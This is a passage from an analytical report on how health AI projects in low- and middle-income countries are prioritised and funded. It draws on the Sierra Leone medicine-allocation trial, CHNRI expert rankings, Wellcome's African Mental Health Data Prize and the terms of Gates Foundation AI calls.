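These foundations could include an agreed list of clinics, common codes for medicines and patient records that different programs can read. Everyone benefits from them, but no single project has much reason to pay for them. If five teams in the invented district each won a $100,000 grant for a different tool, and each spent $60,000 putting the same clinic records into a usable form, they would spend $300,000 in total on groundwork. Doing it once, properly, might cost $150,000. No team could afford that from its own grant, and a team that tried would have no tool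 to show its funder. Once the stock records existed, the pharmacist's forecast would be cheap to build.

Funders can reasonably reply that infrastructure takes years, its benefits are hard to measure, and a data system that nobody uses also wastes money. Project Last Mile is a reason for caution, because it was the kind of groundwork Mateen has in mind and it reached few of Sierra Leone's clinics. PATH also works on health data systems, so it would gain if funders took Mateen's advice.

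Some funders do pay for infrastructure. The Gates Foundation has set aside about a tenth of its $1 billion for "digital foundations", and the Global Fund has invested in digital systems for more than two decades. The Global Fund's *From Pilots to Scale* (2026) largely agrees with Mateen. It warns against stand-alone AI tools that "fragment already stretched systems" and calls for AI that builds on reliable national data. The tuberculosis software partly fits this advice, because national programmes already existed to test and treat the people it flagged. Clinics have no such programme for most other problems that AI developers want to solve.

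### Funders pay for evaluation but rarely require it

Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published, independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and found fewer than 20 from the past ten years. They estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it from about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

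Their main health example is Robot Laura. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of the system and published the results in 2021. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, the warning was correct for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. The system also tended to underestimate the danger to younger women. The auditors recommended telling hospital staff about these problems and recalibrating the system. Auditors found worse problems in a child-welfare system in another Latin American country, but the institutions that commissioned that report never released it.

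Eticas, the group behind the paper, sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. Both have an interest in a rule that would create more work for auditors, which is a reason to check the claim. The obvious place to look is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), the Gates Foundation's joint programme with Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

Wellcome acknowledges that evidence about how well AI tools work in practice is limited. The first call from Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) offered up to $1 million for studies of tools in the early stages of use and up to $3 million for studies of their effects on health and health systems. At least 80% of each grant had to go to organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Applications closed in April 2026, according to J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*.

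EVAH shows that major funders do pay for evaluation, but it does not contradict Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claim that no major funder makes independent evaluation a condition of its ordinary AI grants. Teams volunteer for EVAH, so a team that doubts its own tool can stay away. The call also lets applicants with the expertise carry out the evaluation themselves, so it may not be independent.

The figure of fewer than 20 covers only audits and similar assessments, which typically examine a system's data, errors and bias. It excludes trials like those in Sierra Leone and Mumbai. Studies of what happens to patients are rare too. Mateen says in Global Washington's *AI with Accountability* that there are fewer than a dozen in low-resource settings, and warns that even a model more accurate than a doctor may not benefit patients.

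EVAH limited its first call to tools for frontline workers and excluded narrow, single-use applications and analytics designed mainly for planners, so Sierra Leone's system for allocating medicines would probably have been ineligible. Evidence will therefore accumulate fastest for tools that advise frontline staff, which funders already like. Another effort, by Endless Health and The Agency Fund, measures only how well models perform. Its organisers say studying adoption and users' experience would need more money and expertise.

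Galdon Clavell and Magaard support their case for a requirement with an example from medicine. In 2005, medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed, but a fall that large suggests that many failures had gone unreported while registration was voluntary. A full audit would be too expensive for a $100,000 pilot, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the requirement to be proportionate to a system's power over people.

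Even a strict requirement would leave open how the X-ray software compares with a van full of tablets, because an evaluation would normally compare the software only with a radiologist or with no screening.

### Wrong problem or poor delivery?

When a project disappoints, critics tend to blame the choice of problem, while funders tend to blame implementation. One way to tell which was at fault is to imagine that the tool had worked perfectly, everyone had used it and the money had lasted. If spending the money on a different problem would still have helped local people much more, the team chose the wrong problem; otherwise, something went wrong later.

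| Case | What went wrong | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis X-ray software | Programmes cannot afford to renew licences | Right problem, no lasting source of money |
| Project Last Mile, Sierra Leone | Logistical difficulties kept it to 8% of facilities | Right problem, poor delivery |
| RapidSMS, Rwanda | It had no effect without other support for clinics | Right problem, too little around the tool |
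| Robot Laura, Brazil | Its warnings were less reliable for younger women | A fault in the model |
| Child-welfare scores, Latin America (not health) | The model predicted whether officials would separate a child from its family, not whether the child was in danger | Wrong target variable |
| Language model for policy documents, from the 2024 interviews (not health) | The organisation had wanted a different project and never used this one | Probably the wrong problem |

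Most of the health cases in the table are ordinary failures, and the best example of a wrongly chosen problem comes from outside health. The HIV study in rural Uganda is an example from health, because its own research assistants thought it missed the parish's main problems, but it did not involve AI.

This could mean that funders of health AI choose problems fairly well, or that their mistakes are hard to see. An expired licence is easy to notice, because the machine stops giving results and the programme manager is angry. If a team builds an X-ray reader when the district needed a stock forecast, the reader may work, people may use it and the final report will be favourable. The harm is that the district still has no forecast, which nobody reports.

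Whether a project failed in delivery or in its choice of problem also depends on what the team could have known. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that many of the systems they assessed began with the technology and left maintenance and staffing for later. They point out that a landslide warning is only as valuable as the state's ability to get it to a village and rescue people. If the warning doesn't arrive and nobody could have foreseen that, the failure was one of delivery, but if officials knew from the start that they had no way to pass it on, predicting landslides was the wrong problem to choose. By that standard, tuberculosis software is a good choice for a district with tests and tablets in stock, but it was a poor first choice for the invented district, where the pharmacist had told the team about the empty shelves before it wrote its proposal.

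## Setting research priorities within the country

In the invented district, the only written list of problems was the foundation's call. A list that the district or the country had drawn up earlier would have given the university team something to set against it. There are three main ways to make one:

| Method | Steps | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ranking | Collect ideas, score them against agreed criteria, publish the order | Low; mostly the time of organisers and experts | The result depends on who the experts are and which criteria count most |
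| Interviews and surveys | Ask patients, health workers and officials separately what they would fix first | Travel, interviewers and translation | The questions shape the answers, and officials can ignore them |
| A ministry's own operational problem | Pick a decision that staff already make, agree what would count as better, find a partner to build and test a tool | Staff time, usable data and technical help | It leaves out problems that the ministry does not see |

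### Ranking ideas by score

The most widely used ranking method is named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, or CHNRI. Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led its development with money from the World Bank. More than 200 published exercises have used it, according to Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*. They usually go like this:

1. The organisers define the context: the place, the population, the diseases and the number of years within which the research should pay off.
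2. They agree on criteria. The standard five are whether research could answer the question, whether the result would work, whether a health system could deliver and afford it, how much disease burden it could remove, and whether it would make health fairer.
3. They ask dozens of experts for a few ideas each and merge the duplicates.
4. Each expert scores every idea on every criterion with a yes, a no or sometimes a "maybe", and can leave blanks.
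5. The organisers average the answers. If 40 out of 50 experts say yes, the idea scores 0.8 on that criterion. Its overall score is the average across the criteria.

Funders, patients or members of the public can then give some criteria more weight, which can change the winner. Suppose experts in the invented district score two ideas on three criteria:

| | Feasibility | Burden | Equity | Equal weights | Feasibility counts double |
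|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A: X-ray software | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | **0.70** |
| Idea B: medicine forecast | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.67** | 0.63 |

With equal weights, B wins with (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.67. If feasibility counts double, A wins with (2 × 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.70. A overtakes B once feasibility counts more than 1.25 times as much as each other criterion. A foundation that set the weights could therefore get its X-ray software ranked first without changing any expert's answers. The simplest protection is to fix the weights before anyone sees the scores and to publish the equal-weight ranking as well.

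A gap as small as the one between A and B could also be due to chance. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, 34 experts scored 157 ideas, and the top score of 0.903 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.840 to 0.944. Sometimes the scores barely separate the ideas. *Setting research priorities for global respiratory medicine* reports overall scores between 71.2 and 91.9 out of 100 for projects competing for money within one research programme. Treating ideas with close scores as tied makes more sense than funding the tenth-ranked idea and rejecting the eleventh.

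### Who does the scoring

Rudan and his colleagues found that rankings become stable once about 45 to 55 knowledgeable people have scored the ideas. Needing so few people keeps the method cheap, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if the experts all overlook the same thing.

In a related experiment, about 200 people with the same expertise answered questions that had a correct numerical answer. Their average answers were close to the truth in their own field but entirely inaccurate in other fields. Rudan takes this as support for letting only experts score, with other roles for funders and the public. The result is a reason not to ask experts about subjects outside their field, such as radiologists about supply chains. But the question of which problem matters most has no correct numerical answer, so the experiment doesn't show that experts should settle it alone.

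Finding the experts is also difficult. *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development* sought ideas from 348 people, of whom 74 replied. Seven "leading global technical experts" had already set the terms for the exercise.

National priority-setting exercises vary widely in size. In South Africa's, the first anywhere, six experts scored 63 ideas. India's, on the health and nutrition of mothers and children, collected ideas from 498 experts and had 893 score them. Priorities differed between India's regions, and about 70% of the top-ranked ideas were about delivering care rather than inventing something. An exercise on mothers and newborns across Africa, with over 900 experts, ranked incentives for skilled staff to work in rural areas and better emergency transport among its leading priorities, neither of which would do well in a call for AI projects.

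Funders can still influence the priorities this method produces, because they often help define the context and the criteria. The Gates Foundation gave Rudan two large grants to adapt the method to emerging technologies, such as new vaccines and diagnostics. Experts in those exercises could compare new technologies with each other, but not with better delivery of existing ones.

It is also unclear how much the rankings affect funding. At a 2009 meeting, 16 representatives of funding agencies divided an imaginary $100 among the top priorities for reducing child deaths, and their preferences often differed from the researchers'. A later study found that, of 20 priorities for newborn health that experts had set in 2014, eight had high uptake by 2022, eleven had moderate uptake and one had low uptake. Researchers might have done much of this work without the list.

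### The 2026 ranking of AI research

Song, Ekezie and more than 50 co-authors (2026) applied the method to AI in *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health*. They describe existing research as "often misaligned" with the needs of LMICs. Fifty-one experts scored 155 ideas on feasibility, potential impact on disease burden, potential for a paradigm shift, potential for implementation, and equity.

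The top priority was epidemic preparedness, including outbreak prediction, early-warning systems and better diagnosis of infectious diseases. AI-assisted resource allocation, telemedicine, culturally adapted mobile health services and tools for managing chronic disease also ranked highly.

The experts from LMICs put infectious disease control and fair access to diagnosis first, while those from high-income countries emphasised infrastructure and climate-related analysis. Anyone using the list to represent LMICs should therefore check how many of the 51 experts were in each group, and whether any came from their own country.

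Much of the list resembles what donors already pay for. The Global Fund's tuberculosis software diagnoses an infectious disease, and the Gates Foundation includes diagnostics in its stated plans. The invented foundation could cite the ranking to support its X-ray theme. Outbreak prediction is less prominent in the Gates Foundation's announcement, so the two lists may differ more in order than in content. Nobody has tested this properly by comparing the ranking with the dollar amounts of grants.

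Donors have also funded work on supply problems. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists a grant to inSupply Health, a Kenyan organisation, for using AI in supply chains. In June 2026 the Gates Foundation awarded inSupply Health $750,000 over 12 months for better data, forecasting and procurement planning (*InSupply Health Limited*, 2026). The grant's description doesn't mention AI, so a search for AI funding would miss it.

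The exercise ranks only uses of data science and AI, so a second pharmacist could not have come top, however many experts wanted one. It also scores ideas on their potential for a paradigm shift, which puts a simple reordering rule at a disadvantage. British aid money, through a grant on respiratory disease in Africa, and the International Society of Global Health helped to pay for the work. The society was also behind *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (Song, Adeloye and colleagues, 2024). If many of the 51 experts came from the network that had worked on pandemics, that might partly explain why epidemic preparedness came top, though infectious diseases are a good priority for many LMICs.

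### Asking people directly

Interviews can reveal problems that never reach an expert panel. An early example is *Some Requests for Machine Learning Research from the East African Tech Scene* (Cvitkovic, 2018), which drew on 46 interviews with scientists, engineers and company heads. Their most common request was for models that could handle real-world data, such as surveys with different wordings of the same question. Engineers who worked with text said that people switch languages several times in a sentence, which models trained on one language handled poorly. Many organisations kept handwritten records that software could not read. Other interviewees wanted models that would run on small, low-power devices.

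These were practical requests, and several would have helped the pharmacist, whose stock records might well be on paper. But Cvitkovic found machine learning problems because he was looking for them. He chose East Africa because he had worked there and had connections. Few of his interviewees worked in health, and at least nine were students. Cvitkovic names no funder in the document. The requests date from 2018, and some are easier to meet now, as the Kenyan tool for digitising laboratory documents shows.

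*Nteasee* (2024) focused on health and included the public. It surveyed 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, and interviewed experts in depth. It asked what people knew about AI, what benefits they saw, whether they trusted it in health care, and how they thought it related to fairness and colonialism.

Those answers can help a team design an AI tool that people will accept, but they are less useful for deciding whether to build one. Someone can trust a health chatbot and still want the clinic to have tablets first. A company that sells AI or a foundation with an AI budget has an interest in asking about AI, so it helps to know who paid for a survey before treating it as a measure of need.

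A survey of need could start with open questions and mention software only at the end. In the invented district, two interviewers who each visited two clinics a day would cover all forty in ten working days. At each clinic, they could ask a nurse, a community health worker and a few patients what had gone wrong in the past month and what they would fix first. Some interviews would have to take place in homes or markets to include people who never come to a clinic.

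### A problem the ministry already had

In Sierra Leone, the starting point was a decision the health ministry's National Medical Supplies Agency makes every quarter about how to divide free medicines for pregnant women and young children among more than a thousand facilities. Bastani, Bastani and Chung (2024) report in *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* that donors such as UNICEF supply 70–80% of the medicines, in amounts that vary wildly. About 40% of the monthly records of medicine use were missing. The agency also had too few trucks, and all nine central warehouses were in the capital.

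The agency's spreadsheet estimated demand from the average of the previous three months, so its estimates were slow to reflect the malaria season. When short of time, staff sometimes worked from the previous quarter's requests. A nonprofit helped run the spreadsheet, so the agency already depended on outsiders before it began using machine learning.

The new system is designed to minimise unmet demand. A clinic's unmet demand is its demand minus the sum of its current stock and what the agency sends, or zero if the clinic has enough. Suppose the agency has 100 packs to send to two clinics. One needs 90 and has 10, and the other needs 60 and has 40. An equal split leaves the first clinic 30 packs short and the second with 30 too many. Sending 80 to the first and 20 to the second meets all the demand.

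The hard part is that nobody knows next quarter's demand. For the trial, the model had at most 37 months of records for each product at each facility. Chung and colleagues dealt with this in three ways:

- They trained one model across all the facilities, so that a seasonal rise at clinics with good records could inform forecasts for clinics with poor ones.
- Where records were poor, they pulled the forecast towards a simple estimate based on the number of women and children living nearby.
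- They made the model pay most attention to clinics likely to run short, because a forecasting error does little harm where the shelves are full.

The last technique resembles the decision-focused learning that ARMMAN's partners used. In tests on past data, it improved the results by only 5%. The full system was 27% better than a rule based on population alone, and 98% better than the spreadsheet. The population rule, which does not need a machine learning model, might therefore have closed much of the gap between the spreadsheet and the full system, but the trial did not include it.

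### What the trial found

The estimate of 19% higher consumption in the five trial districts was fairly robust to other methods of analysis, which gave figures from 15% to 27%. The paper's text gives a p-value below 0.01 for the main result, but its table indicates only that it is below 0.05, which fits the published standard error better. The researchers measured consumption on a standardised scale that showed how far each facility was above or below the average for each product. A 19% rise on that scale need not mean 19% more packs, so the trial is better evidence that access improved than of how much it improved.

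Consumption rose by 36% at larger facilities and by 32% at those with previous stockouts, but smaller facilities had no statistically clear gain. The difference partly reflects the agency's policy of favouring hospitals and other large facilities because patients rely on them most. It may also reflect problems that supplying more medicine can't solve. On a field visit, the team found a small health post closed for two days in a row.

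The number of stockouts fell slightly, but this could have been chance. The researchers chose not to target this number because a system could keep it low by stocking every small clinic while sending nothing to a few very busy hospitals.

The government extended the system to the whole country in the third quarter of 2023 and now owns it. By 2026 the system covered more than 70 products, up from 36 at the time of the trial, according to Penn Today. The server fee is only $30 a month, but that excludes the cost of the researchers' time.

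Allocating medicines better doesn't increase the supply or get them to a clinic. In the last quarter of 2023, donors supplied so little that the government made no allocation. Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* (2026) describes how bad roads and heavy rain still delay deliveries. The charity has been working with the government and local health teams on deliveries in six districts.

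### Who started it and who paid

According to the trial paper, three programmes at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, funded the research, and the partnership grew out of earlier work with Macro-Eyes, an American company that sells AI for supply chains. A Macro-Eyes employee co-wrote *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the method.

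Macro-Eyes had already used its technology elsewhere. Grand Challenges' *Machine Learning for a More Efficient Supply Chain* describes a grant for the company's work on vaccine supplies in Tanzania, and Devex's *Taking stock* reports that the Gates Foundation supported that work. In 2020 the company worked with Sierra Leone's government on a system for sending scarce COVID-19 supplies where they were most needed.

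The following year Macro-Eyes (2021) announced $2.1 million to expand in Sierra Leone and two other countries, but did not name the funder. In a prize application published by MIT Solve, *STRIATA built by Macro-Eyes*, the company said the Gates Foundation was funding its work in Sierra Leone, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burkina Faso. This was probably the same money, since both were for three countries.

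The best example of work on a ministry's own problem probably began with a foreign company and a foreign foundation. The problem was clearly local, since dividing up medicines is the agency's job and the Sierra Leone Ministry of Health and Sanitation has its own plan for supply chains, the *National Health Supply Chain Strategy* for 2023–2027. It is less clear who first suggested using AI. Macro-Eyes said in 2021 that the ministry was guiding the choice of uses through a working group, but the company ran the group and had a product to sell. Emails or minutes from 2020 or 2021 would be better evidence than the press release or the research paper.

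### The case for local control

Local staff know things that outsiders would take months to find out. Officials in Sierra Leone knew that some clinics had surplus medicine while others had none, and that supplies had to reach some districts before the floods. The agency also had rules about reserves and minimum quantities for each facility. India's results also show the value of local knowledge, since even a national list would have hidden differences between regions.

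Officials are also more likely to use a tool for a problem they recognise. Chung told Penn Today that people in Freetown worried that an AI tool from abroad might take their jobs, or that they would be blamed if it failed. She spent weeks training them, and the team made the new system look much like the old spreadsheet. Officials could overrule it but mostly followed its recommendations. They might have been much less patient with a tool for a task that wasn't already part of their job.

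Perhaps the most practical argument for setting priorities within the country is that the resulting systems are more likely to be maintained. The agency has to divide up medicines every quarter, so it has a reason to keep the system running after the research money ends. A ministry is less likely to take over funding for a pilot that addressed only a donor's priorities.

These advantages have limits. Outsiders can learn a lot if they stay long enough, as Chung's team did, and international experts don't always prefer new technology. In 2009, the WHO's rankings for reducing child deaths favoured research on making better use of existing treatments, which is close to what the pharmacist wanted.

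### What local control can get wrong

"Local" priorities are often those of a few people in the capital. In Sierra Leone, the delivery schedule has to fit visits by the president and other senior officials, according to Bastani and colleagues. They also note that politicians in many countries would rather pay for something visible than for drivers' wages or truck repairs. For the same reason, a minister might well choose to fund an AI centre over a second pharmacist. Expert rankings don't solve this problem, because the experts tend to be senior academics. Publishing the scores and letting clinic staff and patients set the weights would at least make it harder for a few people to rig the result.

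A country may also have too few researchers to develop its own ideas. In Analytics at Wharton's *Using Machine Learning to Distribute Aid in Sierra Leone with Angel Chung*, Chung said that better data systems and more skilled local staff would improve the tool most. Wahl, Nassiri-Ansari and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence for research capacity strengthening* that researchers in richer countries have generally led priority setting, and examine whether AI could help others lead their own research. Limited capacity is a good reason to bring in technical help but a much weaker reason to let the helpers choose the problem, because a pharmacist can tell which medicines are missing without knowing how to train a model.

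The most serious objection is that a government may ignore or persecute some of its own people. Asiedu and colleagues report that 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality, and that few health programmes serve transgender people, though sexually transmitted infections are a particular concern for them. A ministry in such a country is unlikely to give priority to care for these groups, and people who risk prison will not speak up at a public meeting. An outside funder may then be their only source of help, if it works with them safely and doesn't collect data that could expose them. Overriding the ministry can then be more democratic, in the sense that it gives a say to people whom the official process shuts out.

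Less deliberate neglect is also common. Sierra Leone's health system provides free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, so a man with malaria is not covered. This is a reasonable priority for a poor country with very high maternal mortality, but the man would probably set different priorities.

Early warning of an outbreak that could cross borders helps neighbouring countries as well as the one that pays for it, so a government that counts only its own benefits will spend too little. That is a sound argument for regional or international funding, but it doesn't show that people in poorer countries would overlook such threats if they had the choice. In the 2026 exercise, it was the experts from LMICs who put infectious disease control first.

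## Funding terms that leave the choice of problem to local teams

A local list of priorities is useful only if somebody will fund its top items. Funders can make this more likely by changing their terms on who may lead a project, where the money must go, who writes the themes, who picks the winners, whether applicants may propose something other than AI, and who pays for upkeep. Wellcome, a British health research foundation, changed several of these terms between two rounds of the same prize.

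### A prize with too few South African applicants

Wellcome launched its first Mental Health Data Prize in 2022, for teams in the UK and South Africa. The teams had to use existing data to build digital tools for research into anxiety and depression in young people. Wellcome awarded £1.4 million over three phases, with a top prize of £500,000 shared by three winners. It had consulted researchers and young people beforehand, but fewer South Africans applied than it had hoped. Only one of the 11 projects Wellcome lists has a named South African lead institution, and that project was not among the three winners.

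Ekin Bolukbasi's *How we redesigned our Mental Health Data Prize for scientists in Africa* reports that Wellcome suspected its own design of the prize was to blame. Wellcome ran a survey, held a workshop with African data scientists and consulted experts. It then opened the prize to the whole continent, simplified the structure, allowed more time and added psychosis to the list of conditions. It also offered prospective applicants training and help finding teammates.

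Wellcome's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for a delivery partner* (2023) sought an organisation, preferably in Africa, to finalise the prize's principles and run it. Wellcome chose the African Population and Health Research Center (APHRC), a research institution in Nairobi. By then Wellcome had settled the three conditions, the use of existing data, the size of the prizes and the 12 months that teams would have. It also required everyone to accept its standard grant conditions and follow British data protection law. APHRC therefore had a good deal of control over how the prize reached people, but much less over its subject.

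APHRC reviewed the mental health datasets available across Africa and planned five months of training and matchmaking before applications opened in July 2024. Its applicants' guide, *Mental Health Data Prize*, required the lead organisation to be in Africa and at least 80% of the money to go to African institutions. Applicants could propose their own research question within the three mental health conditions covered by the prize, and ordinary statistics were as acceptable as machine learning.

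According to APHRC's *Information on the Application Review Process*, three outside reviewers would score each proposal that passed the first screening. The best teams would then present to a panel of seven, including two people with lived experience of mental health problems. Wellcome's staff could watch the presentations but not vote. The panel's votes were advisory, though, because Wellcome would make the final decision after receiving APHRC's report on each finalist.

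### What the African teams worked on

The new prize drew 112 applications from 27 countries, by Bolukbasi's count, and ten teams won £200,000 each. The first round's winners had built a tool for combining questionnaires from different studies, a tool for analysing cause and effect, and a dashboard for schools. Several of the African teams worked on the more basic problem of records that were on paper or hard to use.

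One Ugandan team used AI to extract patients' histories from handwritten psychosis charts. The team writes in APHRC's newsletter *Mental Health Data Prize* (2026) that health data science usually assumes a dataset already exists, and that in many African mental health systems "that assumption is wrong". Another Ugandan team entered about 192,000 records from 18 regional hospitals into a database and found that many patients did not return after their first visit. A third built speech recognition for calls to mental hospitals in Uganda and Tanzania, including calls in Luganda and Kiswahili. Other projects studied depression in people with HIV and in pregnant women.

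The problems differed between the two rounds, probably in part because people who knew the local records chose them. But Wellcome had also changed the rules, so the psychosis project would not have fitted the first round, which covered only anxiety and depression. Some of the work was similar across the rounds, and one South African team adapted the first round's questionnaire tool. Since the winners show only what the judges liked, a better test would compare all the applications from both rounds.

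The money was also less widely spread than the applications. Institutions in South Africa and Uganda lead four projects each, and those in Kenya and Malawi lead one each. Kenya had submitted 22 applications, Ethiopia 15 and South Africa only 10. Two universities, Makerere in Uganda and the Witwatersrand in South Africa, lead half of the winning projects.

The requirement to use existing data may partly explain this. The Western Cape's health department, which leads one of the South African projects, already had linked records for 5 million people. A team in a country without such records might have had an equally important problem but no way to study it under these rules.

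The organisers also think they involved people with lived experience too late. They write in the newsletter that some of the best ideas came up late, and that the research teams still made the decisions at first. The judging criteria probably contributed to this, since they gave 5% of the marks for engaging people with lived experience and 20% for originality.

It is too early to say whether the prize improved anyone's care. The team working on depression in people with HIV has a model that predicts who will not recover, but needs more money to try it in clinics. Teams could be invited to apply for further funding, but were not guaranteed it. Participants at the programme's final meeting in June 2026 called for sustained investment, according to APHRC's *African-Led Mental Health Innovations Take Center Stage* (2026).

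### Local leaders and a compulsory tool

The Gates Foundation's first large call for AI projects had similar rules about leadership and money. *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use* (2023) says that AI for LMICs must be "locally driven and owned". It treats the 80% share for local institutions as a priority, but *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Frequently Asked Questions* presents it as a requirement. A team that planned to spend 30% abroad would have had a weaker application under the first document and been ineligible under the second.

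The call said that a proposal should "ideally" address a problem that a country or region had identified as a priority, but the foundation required every proposal to use ChatGPT-4 or a similar model.

The pharmacist in the invented district might have qualified, because one of the call's aims was better allocation of resources. But she would have had to find a use for a language model in a problem that is mostly about forecasting quantities. She would have had two weeks to apply and three months to do the work. The foundation also gave priority to projects that had already completed a pilot, and hers had not.

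Local leadership can change which problem a team works on under a funding call like this, but only among problems that suit the tool. A Ugandan lead is more likely than an American one to notice that callers speak Luganda, but she can't spend the grant on another nurse if she concludes that the hospital needs one.

A much larger American programme also suggests that local leadership makes less difference when the method is fixed. Exemplars in Global Health's *Now is the time to catalyze data science and health innovation* describes the National Institutes of Health's plan to spend $75 million over five years on data science for health in Africa. African institutions lead all seven research hubs. The examples include using images to diagnose eye disease and cervical cancer, predicting risky pregnancies and preparing for pandemics. These are serious problems in Africa, but a foreign funder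 could easily have written the same list. The hubs' leaders may have wanted exactly these projects, or they may have chosen among the problems that data science could address.

Writing about training, Wahl and colleagues also argue that stronger research capacity does not by itself change where funding goes or who sets the agenda.

The Gates Foundation and its partners opened another funding round in October 2023, with separate calls for Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Senegal, South Africa and Africa as a whole (fundsforNGOs, 2023). The pan-African call, the Science for Africa Foundation's *Catalysing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use to Improve Global Health* (2023), gave teams four weeks to apply and up to 12 months to do the work. These terms were a clear improvement, but the call still set AI as the theme.

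### What each term costs the funder

| Change in terms | What the funder gives up | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only local organisations may lead | Projects led by experienced foreign teams | It changes who runs projects; its separate effect on the choice of problem is unknown |
| At least 80% of the money goes to local institutions | Some freedom to pay for expertise elsewhere | It changes who receives the money first, but not necessarily who ends up with it |
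| Local people write the themes | Control over the subject | Nobody seems to have tested this in health AI |
| A local panel picks the winners | Control over individual grants | Wellcome's prize is only a partial test, because Wellcome kept the final decision |
| Solutions without AI are eligible | The certainty of having an AI project to show | Climate Change AI allows a switch to other methods; the effect is unmeasured |
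| The funder pays for upkeep | Money for new projects | It would prevent some failures, such as expired software licences |

The 80% rule is easy to check but easy to meet without changing much. Suppose a team in Kampala receives $80,000 of a $100,000 grant and spends $35,000 of it on cloud computing from an American company. The grant meets the rule, but only $45,000 stays in Uganda. Sometimes that is the best way to spend the money, but a funder that wants to support local institutions should still ask how much of the grant stays in the country.

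Some funders are becoming more flexible about what applicants build. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, has a call on AI and global health that could pay for clinical trial and regulatory infrastructure in LMICs. Applicants must connect their work to AI but don't have to build any. Rules on who leads the work are not steadily getting stricter, since a 2026 call from Grand Challenges encourages proposals led from LMICs but does not require them.

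### A proposal for better competitions

*Rethinking global digital health and AI-for-health innovation challenges* (Farlow, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new design for competitions in which teams try to solve a given problem within a set time. Many of these competitions reward ideas that could make a profit, but profit is a poor guide to what would help people who have little money. Suppose a company earns one cent on each test it sells, and one test in every thousand saves a year of healthy life. A million tests would earn the company $10,000 and save 1,000 years of healthy life. An investor would probably ignore a test that a health ministry would be delighted to have.

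Farlow and colleagues want to judge ideas by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they could prevent. They also suggest using "shadow prices", estimates of what something is worth when its market price is missing or misleading. They admit that measurement is expensive and that people may neglect benefits that are hard to count.

Their other changes concern what happens before and after the event:

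- Organisers would screen ideas early for their likely effect on health, whether they could grow and who would support them afterwards.
- Governments and other local partners would join at the start, since governments often end up with the bill.
- Specialists in putting health tools into practice would work with the teams throughout.
- An incubator would support promising projects for at least two years after the event.

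The screening is meant to save time. If 3,000 people spend three days on a competition, that is 9,000 days, or about 36 years of work at 250 days a year. Most of that work produces nothing lasting. Farlow and colleagues cite studies of hackathons (short events for building software) that found only 5–7% of projects showed any activity six months later.

The proposal is sensible, though some of its authors work for organisations that run or advise on such competitions. Farlow and colleagues want people in LMICs to decide how resources are used, but the proposal leaves open who chooses the problem a competition is meant to solve. A foundation could adopt every item on the list above and still run a competition for X-ray software in the invented district. Before inviting any teams, the organisers could ask the district to name the problem.

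Funders have since tried parts of this design, though not necessarily because of the paper. Wellcome's African prize offered training before the competition and support during the projects, but did not guarantee two years of help afterwards. Evidence for AI in Health, which funds evaluations, screens applicants strictly. HIFA's *$60 Million to Evaluate AI Decision Support Tools for Frontline Health Workers* says that tools must be past the proof-of-concept stage and already have clinics ready to use them. This should waste less time, but like UNICEF's requirement for a prototype, it favours problems that developers have already chosen. Nobody seems to have compared the redesigned competitions with ordinary ones.

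### Governments as funders

A government that pays for health AI itself can set its own terms, but clear examples are hard to find. DevelopmentAid's *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use to Improve Global Health* lists the South African Medical Research Council, a public body, as the contracting authority for South Africa's part of the October 2023 round. A domestic institution therefore had a role in running the call, but the listing doesn't show that the money was South African, and the theme was the same as elsewhere.

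Governments may have more influence when they pay for the data. One of the South African winners of Wellcome's prize built its platform together with government-funded research networks. Such data can support many projects, including some that no foreign funder has thought of, and a government that controls access to the data can attach conditions. It could, for example, require every outside team to spend part of its grant on a problem from the health ministry's list.

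A ministry could also strengthen its position by contributing a small amount of its own money. If it puts $50,000 into a $500,000 project, it has a reason to ask awkward questions and a better claim to a vote. But poor countries would struggle to contribute even this much, and a funder that required it would shut out the poorest.

### Objections and replies

Donors have to justify their spending to their boards or taxpayers, and a trustee who approved money for AI might reasonably object if it was spent on a van. A board could avoid this by approving a place, a budget and a way of measuring results, and letting the district choose the problem. Wellcome's prize shows that a funder can delegate most of the judging and still keep a veto. This approach works less well for an agency that may legally fund only research, or for a company donating its own software. Such funders can still do useful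 work, but they shouldn't describe an AI-only call as locally driven without saying who chose the AI.

Open calls are also harder to judge. Reviewers could use DALYs to compare a van with an app, but estimates made before a project starts are partly guesswork, and the team with the best health economist may produce the most impressive ones. Judging would be easier if the district chose its problem first and reviewers compared only proposals to solve it, though this takes longer and costs more to organise. When proposals are too close to rank, the funder could draw lots, which APHRC's rules allowed as a last resort.

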